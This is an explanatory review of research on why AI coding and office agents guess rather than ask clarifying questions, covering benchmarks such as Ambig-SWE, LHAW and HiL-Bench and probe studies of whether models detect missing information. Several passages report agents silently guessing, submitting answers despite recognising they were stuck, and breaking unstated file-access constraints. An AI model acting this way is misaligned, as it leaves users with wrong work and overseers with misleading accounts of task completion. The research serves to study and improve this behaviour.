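# Why AI agents guess instead of asking clarifying questions

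## Underspecified instructions and how asking is tested

An underspecified instruction leaves out information needed to do a task as the user wants it done. For example, "Add pagination to the orders page" calls for splitting a long list into parts, but leaves open whether customers should click through numbered pages or keep scrolling while more orders load. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from logs of real work in which the developer wanted page navigation and the coding agent built infinite scroll. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or searching the web, so when it misreads an instruction, somebody has to undo the finished work.

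An agent that gets the pagination request has four options. It can look up the missing detail, for example by opening the customers page and copying the style used there. It can ask the developer for the detail, which is called a clarifying question, before or during the work. It can assume an answer and carry on. An open assumption comes with a note ("I used numbered pages, tell me if you wanted scrolling"), while a silent one stays hidden until somebody opens the page. Finally, the agent can stop without finishing the work.

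When an agent takes no action, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking, refusing, putting the task off and ending the run without an informative reply. Chat models can also give several answers in one reply, each for a different case, which Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) call hedging in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. Hedging rarely works in code, because the orders page has to behave one way or the other.

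### Kinds of gap

Information is missing when the instruction leaves it out, ambiguous when the wording supports several readings, and contradictory when two parts of the instruction cannot both hold. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from database questions. A request to count "quick pit stops" is missing a time limit for "quick", a filter for countries in the Middle East is ambiguous because people draw the region differently, and a question about northern California schools contradicts itself by naming southern ones. The same detail can be missing in one wording and ambiguous in another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, rewrote a task that asked for the number of lines in a file in two ways. One version is ambiguous because it asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the other is missing information because it names the file but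 not what to produce.

Researchers also sort gaps by what is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories: the goal, the constraints on how to reach it, the inputs to work from, and the context needed to understand the request, such as who "the team" is in "send the report to the team".

Whether an agent should ask depends more on where the answer can be found. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the location of the files that need changing, which an agent can find by searching the code, from the behaviour the user expects, which nobody may have written down. The pagination request could involve either kind of information. If every other list in the shop has numbered pages, a sensible colleague would copy them without asking. But searching the code won't show what the user expects if the orders page is the first long list in the project.

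It is hard to tell from the wording alone which details an agent can work out for itself, so Pu and colleagues let agents try. They remove a detail, run the task several times and compare how the runs end:

- The gap is benign if the runs all reach the same successful result, because the agents reliably inferred the detail.
- It is divergent if some runs succeed but the results vary.
- It is outcome-critical if every run fails.

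Removing a detail can leave an instruction that is still complete. If "between the ages of 18 and 34" is cut from a request to find users of that age, the result is a complete request to find all users. Every run then "fails" in the same way because the agent follows the new instruction exactly. Pu and colleagues use a language model as a judge to weed out such cases. Their labels also depend on which agents attempted the tasks, since a stronger agent may find or guess a missing detail that a weaker one could not.

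### The three-condition experiment

Much of the research on coding agents builds on SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent writes a patch, or change to the code, and automatic tests check that it resolves the issue without breaking anything that worked before. For a subset called SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the issues for clear descriptions and fair tests and kept 500, according to *UTBoost* (2025). This subset is especially useful for studying missing information because experimenters can start from an instruction they have reason to think is complete.

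The standard experiment runs the same task under three conditions, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues call Full, Hidden and Interaction. In Full, the agent receives the complete instruction. In Hidden, it receives a version with details removed and has nobody to ask. In Interaction, it receives the same reduced version but can ask a user questions.

In these experiments, the user is simulated by a second language model that has the full instruction and answers the agent's questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user answers only from the original issue and a list of the files to change, and otherwise replies that it does not have the information. In *LHAW*, it answers questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. These rules keep the simulated user from inventing requirements. However, it replies at once and has every detail the experimenters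 removed, so a real person may well help an agent less.

To choose which details to remove from an instruction, Pu and colleagues have a language model mark the removable pieces and give each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability estimates whether an agent could infer it. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so even a vital detail gets zero priority if its guessability is 1. They also keep only tasks on which agents do reasonably well with full information, because otherwise a failure on the reduced version might only show that the task was too hard.

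Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead had a model shorten each issue, then compared the shortened issues with ones that SWE-bench's annotators had marked as underspecified. The naturally underspecified issues contained more code snippets, error messages and links, along with half-finished thoughts, so they often included clues that the artificial ones lacked. They could not replace the artificial ones, though, because they have no complete versions to compare against.

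How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on its scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and division of labour (some papers call it a harness). Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four scaffolds. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An asking rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and quoting it for the model alone can mislead.

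Tests also differ in whether the agent can choose to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory for their main comparison because the models otherwise rarely asked. Pu and colleagues gave the agent a tool for asking and let it decide whether to use it. The compulsory test measures how well an agent questions a user and uses the answers, while the voluntary test combines that skill and the decision to ask in a single score.

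### The recovered share

The three scores combine into one figure, the recovered share, which is the part of the lost performance that an agent regains when it can ask:

recovered share = (with asking − without) / (full − without)

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with full information, 50 with details removed, and 68 when it can ask a user for the missing details. Removing the details reduces the number solved by 30, and asking raises it by 18, so the recovered share is 18/30, or 60%.

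Two other percentages from the same scores are easy to confuse with this one. When the agent could ask, it scored 68, which is 85% of its full-information score of 80 and 36% higher than its score of 50 without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe their best recovery, 80%, as a share of full-information performance in one place and as a share of the performance gap in another. The surrounding text fits the first description.

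The recovered share becomes unstable when removing details barely lowers the score, because the denominator is then small. It can also exceed 100%. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved 88% of tasks with full information, 69% with details removed and 91% when it could ask, a recovered share of about 116%. (Some of the original tasks appear in several reduced versions, so the scores are not exactly comparable.) Chance also affects the scores. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when the asking tool was available, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

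### Why a test needs someone to ask

Suppose one agent builds numbered pages after checking that the rest of the shop uses them, and another builds them on a whim. If the tests expect numbered pages, both agents pass, so the score doesn't distinguish sound judgement from luck. Elfeki and colleagues make this complaint about the main coding benchmarks, where an agent that silently guesses right scores the same as one that would have asked.

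In a test where nobody replies, an agent that asks does worse than one that guesses. Suppose no file shows which of two designs the user wants, and both are equally likely. An agent that guesses passes half the time, while one that asks and waits never passes, even though the user might have preferred a ten-second exchange to a 50% chance of getting the wrong page.

Repeated runs can show that some successes were lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues ran every combination of task, model and scaffold three times. On incomplete instructions, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in 39.9% of cases but all three times in only 11.0%. However, repetition cannot detect a guess that an agent makes the same way every time. An agent that always builds numbered pages will pass every run if numbered pages happen to be right, even though it has no information about what this particular user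 wants.

*AM-Bench* had no user to answer questions either, so when an agent asked for clarification, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's score with the average score of the same model and scaffold on the fully specified task. This estimate gives the agent credit for asking, but it generously assumes that the reply would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would then have worked as if it had known all along.

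### How often instructions are underspecified

There is no good general figure for how common underspecified instructions are, partly because researchers define the term differently. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count an instruction as underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any prompt that omits an essential requirement and leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. A great many ordinary prompts fit that description.

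The most direct count of underspecified requests comes from Herlihy and colleagues, who drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classified them with a language model. More than 23% lacked important information, which made them difficult to answer well, as in a request for parking near 72nd Street. The researchers suspect that the figure is higher for novices, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting. Asking would not fill all of these gaps, because users sometimes don't have the missing information. In one of the researchers' examples, a person does not know why a friend barely talks to them any more.

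Many omissions do no harm, because the model does the right thing anyway. Yang and colleagues wrote 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as a warning about bad weather. The three models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest met the most unstated requirements, so current models may well do better. But when developers moved to another version of a model, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem, since accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%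 as the list grew.

The evidence for coding agents comes from developers' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers 20,574 sessions and 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. A language model labelled the episodes and attributed 15.36% of them to an underspecified instruction, or about one episode for every eight sessions. Among episodes in which the agent had misread what the developer wanted, the share was 44.10%. These figures exclude guesses that turned out right and wrong guesses that the developer fixed without objecting. The labels are also rough. They matched the experts' judgment of the cause 72% of the time, and for about a quarter of episodes the cause could not be identified from the log.

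Developers don't always see an incomplete request as a mistake. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages to coding assistants and found that people tend to ask for something, look at the result and then refine the request. For a small change, that may be quicker than answering questions in advance. It also means that much of the specifying happens after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from public projects. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts, for many reasons besides missing details.

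## Whether models notice that information is missing

An agent that doesn't ask about an incomplete instruction may not have noticed that information is missing, or it may have noticed and carried on anyway. In the first case, the agent needs better detection, which some scaffolds assign to a separate agent. In the second, the agent needs a different threshold for deciding when to ask.

### Telling complete issues from shortened ones

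*Ambig-SWE* includes an experiment on whether models notice missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first posted the study in February 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, after adding newer models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, about 18% of an issue's words remained in its summary.

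They then gave agents either the complete issue or the summary, chosen at random, and told them they could ask the user questions. This note came in three strengths:

- The neutral version told the agent to ask short, targeted questions if critical details were missing, and otherwise to go ahead.
- Moderate encouragement told it to check for missing details before attempting a solution, and to skip questions only when absolutely sure.
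- Strong encouragement added that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

A false positive here is a question about a complete issue, and a false negative is a failure to ask about a summary. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent chose correctly. Since about half of the issues were complete, an agent that never asks scores about 50%. Each cell below gives accuracy, false positives and false negatives, in percent.

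| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 / 8 / 44 | 74 / 10 / 42 | 89 / 3 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 / 0 / 81 | 84 / 24 / 9 | 76 / 36 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 / 0 / 97 | 57 / 2 / 90 | 63 / 6 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 / 30 / 31 | 57 / 8 / 83 | 51 / 4 / 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 / 46 / 57 | 47 / 95 / 9 | 52 / 93 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 / 0 / 100 | 50 / 0 / 100 | 50 / 0 / 100 |

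Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, although it was one of the two best models at programming in the group. Under strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on roughly 94% of the summaries but also on roughly 93% of the complete issues, so its questions barely indicated whether anything was missing. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew, which the researchers call counterintuitive and do not explain.

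Strong encouragement to ask raised Claude Sonnet 4's asking rate on summaries from 56% to 82%, while its rate on complete issues fell from 8% to 3%. If the prompt had only made the model readier to ask, unnecessary questions should have become more common too, as they did for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The stronger wording may have made Sonnet 4 check more carefully, or it may already have been able to tell that many of the summaries were incomplete, and the neutral wording wasn't enough to make it ask. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

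The 89% probably overstates how well the model notices missing information, because the gaps were so large. An agent could tell a summary from a bug report with error messages and code by length and style, without working out what the task requires. One missing detail in a long, otherwise complete issue would be much harder to spot.

But some of the false negatives may have been reasonable decisions. The scoring assumes that every summary calls for a question, yet agents solved some of them without asking. In one run, Qwen 3 Coder worked on a summary about two-digit years in web dates. It recalled the relevant internet standards, assumed that the existing cutoff year was causing the problem, and wrote a correct fix. This may reflect real expertise, or the model may have seen the public fix during training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues raise both possibilities for the models that did well without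 asking.

An agent that states its assumption and continues is also counted as having failed to notice the missing information. A fairer test would record that behaviour separately. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a question and write a report, sorts replies into three groups: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and proceeded, or it showed no sign of noticing that information was missing.

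### What agents ask when they have to

In the main experiment in *Ambig-SWE*, the prompt told the agent that the user had held back helpful details and required it to ask for them in no more than three exchanges, so the agent didn't have to notice that anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions anyway, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only write questions. It then asked more than any other model. An inability to write questions therefore doesn't explain its silence in the detection test.

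All six models resolved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, and significantly more in Full than in Interaction. The resolve rates below are weighted averages of the rates Vijayvargiya and colleagues report for runs in which the agent obtained the locations of the files to change and runs in which it did not.

| Model | Resolved in Interaction | As a share of the Full rate | Questions per issue |
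|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.03 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | about 80% | 3.80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | about 80% | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 7% | 59% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.61 |

By this arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved about 69% of the complete issues and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 50%. (One passage in the paper gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Interaction, but those figures appear to be left over from an earlier version.) The two newest models had up to 100 steps per issue and the others had up to 30, so part of their lead comes from the extra steps.

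The paper reports that interaction improves performance by "up to 74%". This is a relative gain over the solve rate in the Hidden setting. It can't be a gain of 74 percentage points, because no model solved more than about 62% of issues in the Interaction setting.

The remaining gap between Interaction and Full is also a little unfair to the agents, because in Full they were given both the issue and the developers' discussion of it. In Interaction, the simulated user had both, and the agent had three exchanges to get information it could only guess existed.

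The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what they could not find there, while DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details they could have looked up. One issue concerned a tool that copies documentation between related pieces of code and fails on "properties", a Python feature. DeepSeek-v2 asked what the tool was for and how it currently worked, which it could have learned from the code. Llama 3.1 asked about known workarounds, which the simulated user knew nothing about. On another issue, about a method that fails on a certain kind of input, Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the method's name, which the user gave, and for an example of input that should work.

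The researchers estimated how much each model learned by converting its knowledge of the task before and after the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measuring the distance between the two lists. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171, so Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much with a third fewer questions. The measure weights trivial and vital details equally, which may favour models that ask about everything.

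Learning more did not reliably lead to more solved issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 had almost identical scores for information gained (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet resolved 40% of issues and Haiku 28%. Qwen 3 Coder resolved 52% of issues when it obtained file locations and 55% when it didn't. In the logs, it received the locations and then searched the code for them anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% with locations and 38% without, though it obtained them for only about 45 issues. The agents chose when to ask, so the runs with and without locations cover different issues, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of the information.

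Being able to ask also didn't reduce the number of steps the models took. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, while Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way. Without answers, though, Sonnet 4 explored so widely and tried so many solutions that the researchers ran only 100 of the 500 issues in that condition to limit the cost.

### Newer models

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three newer models, giving them a tool for asking questions and letting them decide whether to use it. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The tasks came from the *LHAW* collection, where Pu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three of their benchmarks.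 Some gaps in that collection are benign, so the ideal rate may be well below 100%, but it is hard to defend Gemini 3 Flash's failure to ask in any session as good judgement.

These sessions also show a weakness in the detection test. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions that an agent asked in its first three turns, reasoning that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. A three-turn window would miss many such questions, especially from agents that read the code before asking.

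More recent models still rarely ask. In *AM-Bench*, versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 asked in roughly one run in ten in scaffolds other than NullClaw. Huang and colleagues found that the rates varied more between scaffolds than between models. Since the same five models received the same tasks in every scaffold, this is some evidence that failing to notice missing information isn't the only cause. But a scaffold also controls what a model reads, so it could affect whether the model notices that information is missing as well as whether it asks.

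### Finding the one missing fact

An agent can know that an instruction is incomplete and still not know what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates the skill of knowing what to ask by using problems that lack exactly one fact. In its simplest example, the problem is to work out how many eggs Janet has after eating one, but the starting number isn't given.

In equations, the problem is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, where x₀ is the number of eggs she started with and y is the number left. Nobody can calculate y without x₀. More generally, each problem has a set of variables, constraints that link them, some known values and a target variable. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. Li and colleagues used only underspecified problems in which learning the value of one more variable would determine the target.

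This means that whether a question is correct depends on logic, not taste. The model chooses from a list that includes every candidate question and "no questions needed". The right choice is to ask how many eggs Janet had, because the answer is enough to solve the problem. Asking how many she ate is wrong because the problem already gives that number.

The benchmark has four sets of problems. Two contain school mathematics problems, written in words in one set and as equations in the other. In the logic set, the model reads rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and chooses which of her traits to ask about to determine whether a claim is true. In the planning set, the model must rearrange a stack of blocks without knowing the full starting arrangement, and chooses the one observation that would reveal the shortest plan.

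The leading models of late 2024 and early 2025, among them GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly on more than 80% of the mathematics problems but only 40–50% of the logic and planning problems. The logic and planning scores are better than they look because the lists of options were long. If s of n options are correct, someone picking at random without repeats needs (n + 1)/(s + 1) tries on average to find a correct one. The egg problem, with three options and one correct, would take 2 tries on average. The logic problems would take an average of 6.1 tries and the planning problems 18.5.

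The models often failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve once the missing fact was filled in. This may be because the two tasks require different kinds of reasoning. With every fact supplied, a solver can combine what it knows until it reaches the target. To choose a question, it must work backwards from the target through the constraints to the unknown that blocks it, or test the candidates one by one. Li and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the depth of this backward search in logic problems than in planning problems, which suggests that the models used different strategies for each.

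The models could also answer "not sure", but on the planning problems they tended not to, even though they were wrong more than half the time.

Models have become far better at formal reasoning since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, though the separation between solving and asking may persist. *QuestBench* is also easier than real use because it supplies the list of possible questions, which no user does, and removes only one fact. A solver that lacks several facts still faces a one-fact problem after asking for all but the last, so accuracy on one missing fact is a ceiling for accuracy on several.

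### Signals inside the model

Agents sometimes indicate that information is missing but don't ask for it. In *HIL-BENCH*, a model could say that it was stuck and submit an answer anyway. Most silent guesses include no such statement, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it registered the gap.

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about the prompt from those numbers alone. If a probe can separate complete problems from incomplete ones, the activations contain information about whether a problem is complete.

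In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built such probes for six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and trained the probe to predict from them whether the question was answerable. The test questions came from six datasets, two for each of three reasons a question may have no answer: a mathematics problem omits a quantity, a passage omits the answer to a question about it, or nobody knows the answer.

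They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unanswerable question than to a randomly chosen answerable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | Unseen questions from the same dataset | 0.94–0.98 (averages by model) |
| One mathematics dataset | The other mathematics dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
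| One passage dataset | The other passage dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions that nobody can answer | Mathematics with a missing quantity | 0.46–0.57 |

The mathematics results are the strongest evidence that the models detect missing information. In one of the datasets, each unanswerable problem is a minimally edited copy of an answerable one, so the two use almost the same words. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.24 on that dataset, worse than guessing, while the probes separated the two kinds of problem well.

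It is less clear how well the signal transfers to dissimilar data. Transfer between mathematics and one of the passage datasets ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 with one method of choosing the layer, but fell as low as 0.38 with another. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "you haven't told me", despite the result in the last row of the table. They do so because a word-frequency classifier does very well on the questions that nobody can answer, and because the apparent separation shrank or vanished in some models under stricter checks.

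A request to an assistant often becomes clear over several messages, so the researchers also built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one detail of a task per turn. The tasks involve solving school mathematics problems, writing small Python functions and turning data into sentences. A fixed rule labels each of the 1,661 turns as underspecified if the user has not yet revealed every essential detail. In 21% of the conversations, the user reveals the last essential detail before the final turn, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the end of the conversation.

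Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. In the middle and later layers, where they had worked best, they scored at or below chance for three of the four models tested. In 74–98% of conversations, they classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too soon. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but much of that came from the turn number. Comparing only turns with the same number lowered the score to 0.76–0.86, and a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did about as well. The activations do contain information about whether the task is complete, but because the text does too, this part of the study doesn't show that the models had worked out that something was missing.

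Without intervention, the models answered too early in 92–99% of the conversations. The researchers then used a fixed prompt to make the model ask one question whenever the probe put the probability of a gap at 0.5 or more. A simulated user replied with one of the unrevealed details. The probe flagged 68–90% of the underspecified turns, and 74–88% of the turns it flagged were underspecified, compared with 54–58% for turns flagged at random. The share of conversations with premature answers fell to 23–69%.

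The final answers improved much less. Success rose from 60% to 68% for Granite and from 51% to 58% for Gemma, fell from 76% to 69% for Qwen, and did not change significantly for Ministral. A trigger that used the true labels did at most 8 percentage points better than the probe, so better detection would have added little. Most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the user's answers. Answering too early also did little harm in this set-up, because the user went on to supply the missing details and the model could revise its reply. A coding agent that answers too early may already have rewritten a dozen files, and its user may never mention the missing detail.

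For single questions, the difficulty was instead setting the trigger's cutoff, because a probe can rank questions well within each dataset and still need a different cutoff for each. With a cutoff set on other kinds of data, the Qwen and Granite probes flagged 94–99% of the mathematics problems, including most of the complete ones, and none of the questions from one passage dataset. The trigger still raised the share of correct responses (refusing unanswerable questions and answering the rest correctly) from 32–43% to 52–61%, but a one-line instruction to abstain when a question can't be answered did better, at 58–66%.

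The one-line instruction made the models behave much better without adding information about any question, so at least some of their wrong answers came from a tendency to answer rather than a failure to detect that information was missing. The probe results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They show that a classifier can detect missing information from the models' activations, but Kamiński and colleagues did not alter those activations to see whether the models' behaviour would change.

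### Gaps that leave no clue

One of their conversations shows that even a better probe may miss a gap when the problem looks complete without the missing fact. In the full problem, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, which raises $108. The user first mentions only the 6 trays, and the probe puts the probability of a gap at 0.995. The probability drops to 0.793 after the model asks how many muffins each tray holds, and to 0.345 after it asks the price. The trigger then stays off, and the model multiplies the three numbers to get $144. The user mentions the donation in the next message, and the model corrects its answer.

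Under the researchers' labels, the third turn counts as a failure to detect missing information, but a careful person might well have given the same answer. The only hint of a donation was the user's phrase "The muffins I do sell", and without it the problem would have looked complete.

Agents often finish a task but break rules that the instructions state vaguely or leave out. When Huang and colleagues removed or blurred the goal of a task, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions. When they did the same to a constraint, such as which files the agent may open, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the original rules fell by 73.0 points. Rereading the request won't reveal a rule that it never mentions, so the agent would have to reach the restricted file and consider whether it was allowed to open it.

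## Gaps that appear only during the work

Suppose a user asks an agent for the ten schools with the best overall rating. The request looks complete, so the agent has no reason to ask a question until it opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names and no note on which one is the overall rating. In a similar coding case, an instruction calls for a warning about an outdated interface, and the agent discovers that the warning needs a version number and a particular format, neither of which anyone has supplied.

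Both cases come from HiL-Bench (Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark). Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests AI models, released it in April 2026. The benchmark's tasks contain blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that an agent must resolve to complete the task correctly. To see how many blockers agents find only by exploring, the researchers gave them just the instruction, without access to the code and databases. The share of blockers the agents found fell from 63% to 11%.

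Some of the other blockers were visible in the text, but the models overlooked them. One database request, for example, is for hydrocarbons that contain metals, which is a contradiction because hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen. Still, checking a request for completeness before starting work would miss most of the blockers these agents found later.

### How the blockers were made

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and half from BIRD, a collection of questions that the agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. Scale AI chose tasks that leading models already did well on. Expert annotators then added three to five blockers to each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The annotators could edit the code, the column descriptions or the data as well as the instruction,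 but they could not leave an obvious gap such as "TODO".

Scale Labs' current results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists seven criteria for a blocker. It must be realistic, fit the task, and matter enough that the work fails unless it is resolved. It must also have one exact answer that the agent can't find in the files or guess and that no other blocker gives away. A timeout in milliseconds can qualify, but three retries or port 8080 can't, because an experienced developer would try those first.

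Independent auditors reviewed the blockers, and then models attempted the tasks. Scale AI kept a task only if the pass rate was below 5% without questions and at least one model reached 85% with every answer supplied up front.

During the test, the agent can send questions to a tool called ask_human, which uses an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of a person. The model compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. To keep replies consistent, the tool returns the answer the annotators wrote if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

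It also makes the tool stricter than most colleagues. A question such as "How should the ratings work?" may be too broad to get an answer, and a question that covers three blockers gets an answer about only one of them. When the researchers compared the tool's decisions with human labels, they found that it had wrongly rejected about 9% of the relevant questions.

### Scoring the questions

Ask-F1 combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

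Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 4/50, or 8%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. Their ordinary average is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

If each relevant question resolves one blocker, the formula simplifies to 2h / (2h + w + m), where h is the number of blockers resolved, w the number of wasted questions and m the number of blockers missed. In the example, that is 8 / (8 + 46 + 1). A wasted question therefore lowers the score as much as a missed blocker, which is odd, since a wasted question takes a few seconds of the user's time and a missed blocker ruins the task. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four blockers scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that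 asks 50 questions, even though it has far less information about what the user wants.

Ask-F1 therefore needs to be read alongside the share of tasks completed. HiL-Bench reports this share as Pass@3, which counts a task as completed if at least one of three independent runs solves it correctly.

### Results in April 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original results, passed 91% of the database tasks with full information and 38% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its pass rate fell from 69% to 12%. Since agents pass almost none of these tasks without asking, its questions recovered at most about 42% of the performance lost to missing information on databases and 17% on software.

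The researchers later added newer models. The table below gives percentages from that larger set, in which the figures for Opus 4.6 differ slightly from the ones above. Each cell lists Pass@3, precision and recall, in that order.

| Model | Database tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 26 / 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 / 36 / 59 | 5 / 48 / 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 / 69 / 52 | 32 / 43 / 55 |
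| GPT-5.4 | 17 / 54 / 23 | 1 / 52 / 27 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 / 55 / 14 | 2 / 57 / 24 |

More than half of GPT-5.3 Codex's questions were relevant, but it asked so few that it missed most of the blockers. Most models did worse on software than on database requests, though GPT-5.5 did slightly better. Scale Labs attributes the weaker software results to conventions that models know from other code, which they can use to fill a gap plausibly. A database request for "overcrowded" schools has no such convention, so it is easier to see that somebody has to define the word.

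Pass rates are so low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker in a task. If an agent finds each blocker independently 61% of the time, the rate for Opus 4.6 on databases, it will find all four in about 14% of runs (0.61⁴) and succeed at least once in three independent runs about 36% of the time. Opus 4.6 actually scored 39%. With one blocker per task, an agent equally good at asking would score much higher.

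### Three ways to fail

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to label more than 3,600 failed runs, and they describe a different pattern for each family of models.

GPT models acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another run, the model wrote a query that relied on a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the production database. Giving GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex the ask_human tool hardly changed how they failed. They asked between one and two questions per task, though the average task had almost four blockers.

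Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it represents only nine of 20 database runs, and Claude had no ask_human tool in those runs. With the tool, the count was eight out of 20, or 40%, compared with 29–35% for the GPT models and Gemini. Claude was the only model that explicitly reported that a task was infeasible.

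On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, imprecise questions. It asked 6.6 per task, the most of the four models in this analysis, and only 36% were relevant. On software tasks, Claude asked more questions than Gemini (4.7 per task versus 2.7), and a smaller share were relevant (26% versus 48%). So imprecise questions seem to depend on the kind of task as well as the model, which fits poorly with the researchers' view that each model family has a stable signature.

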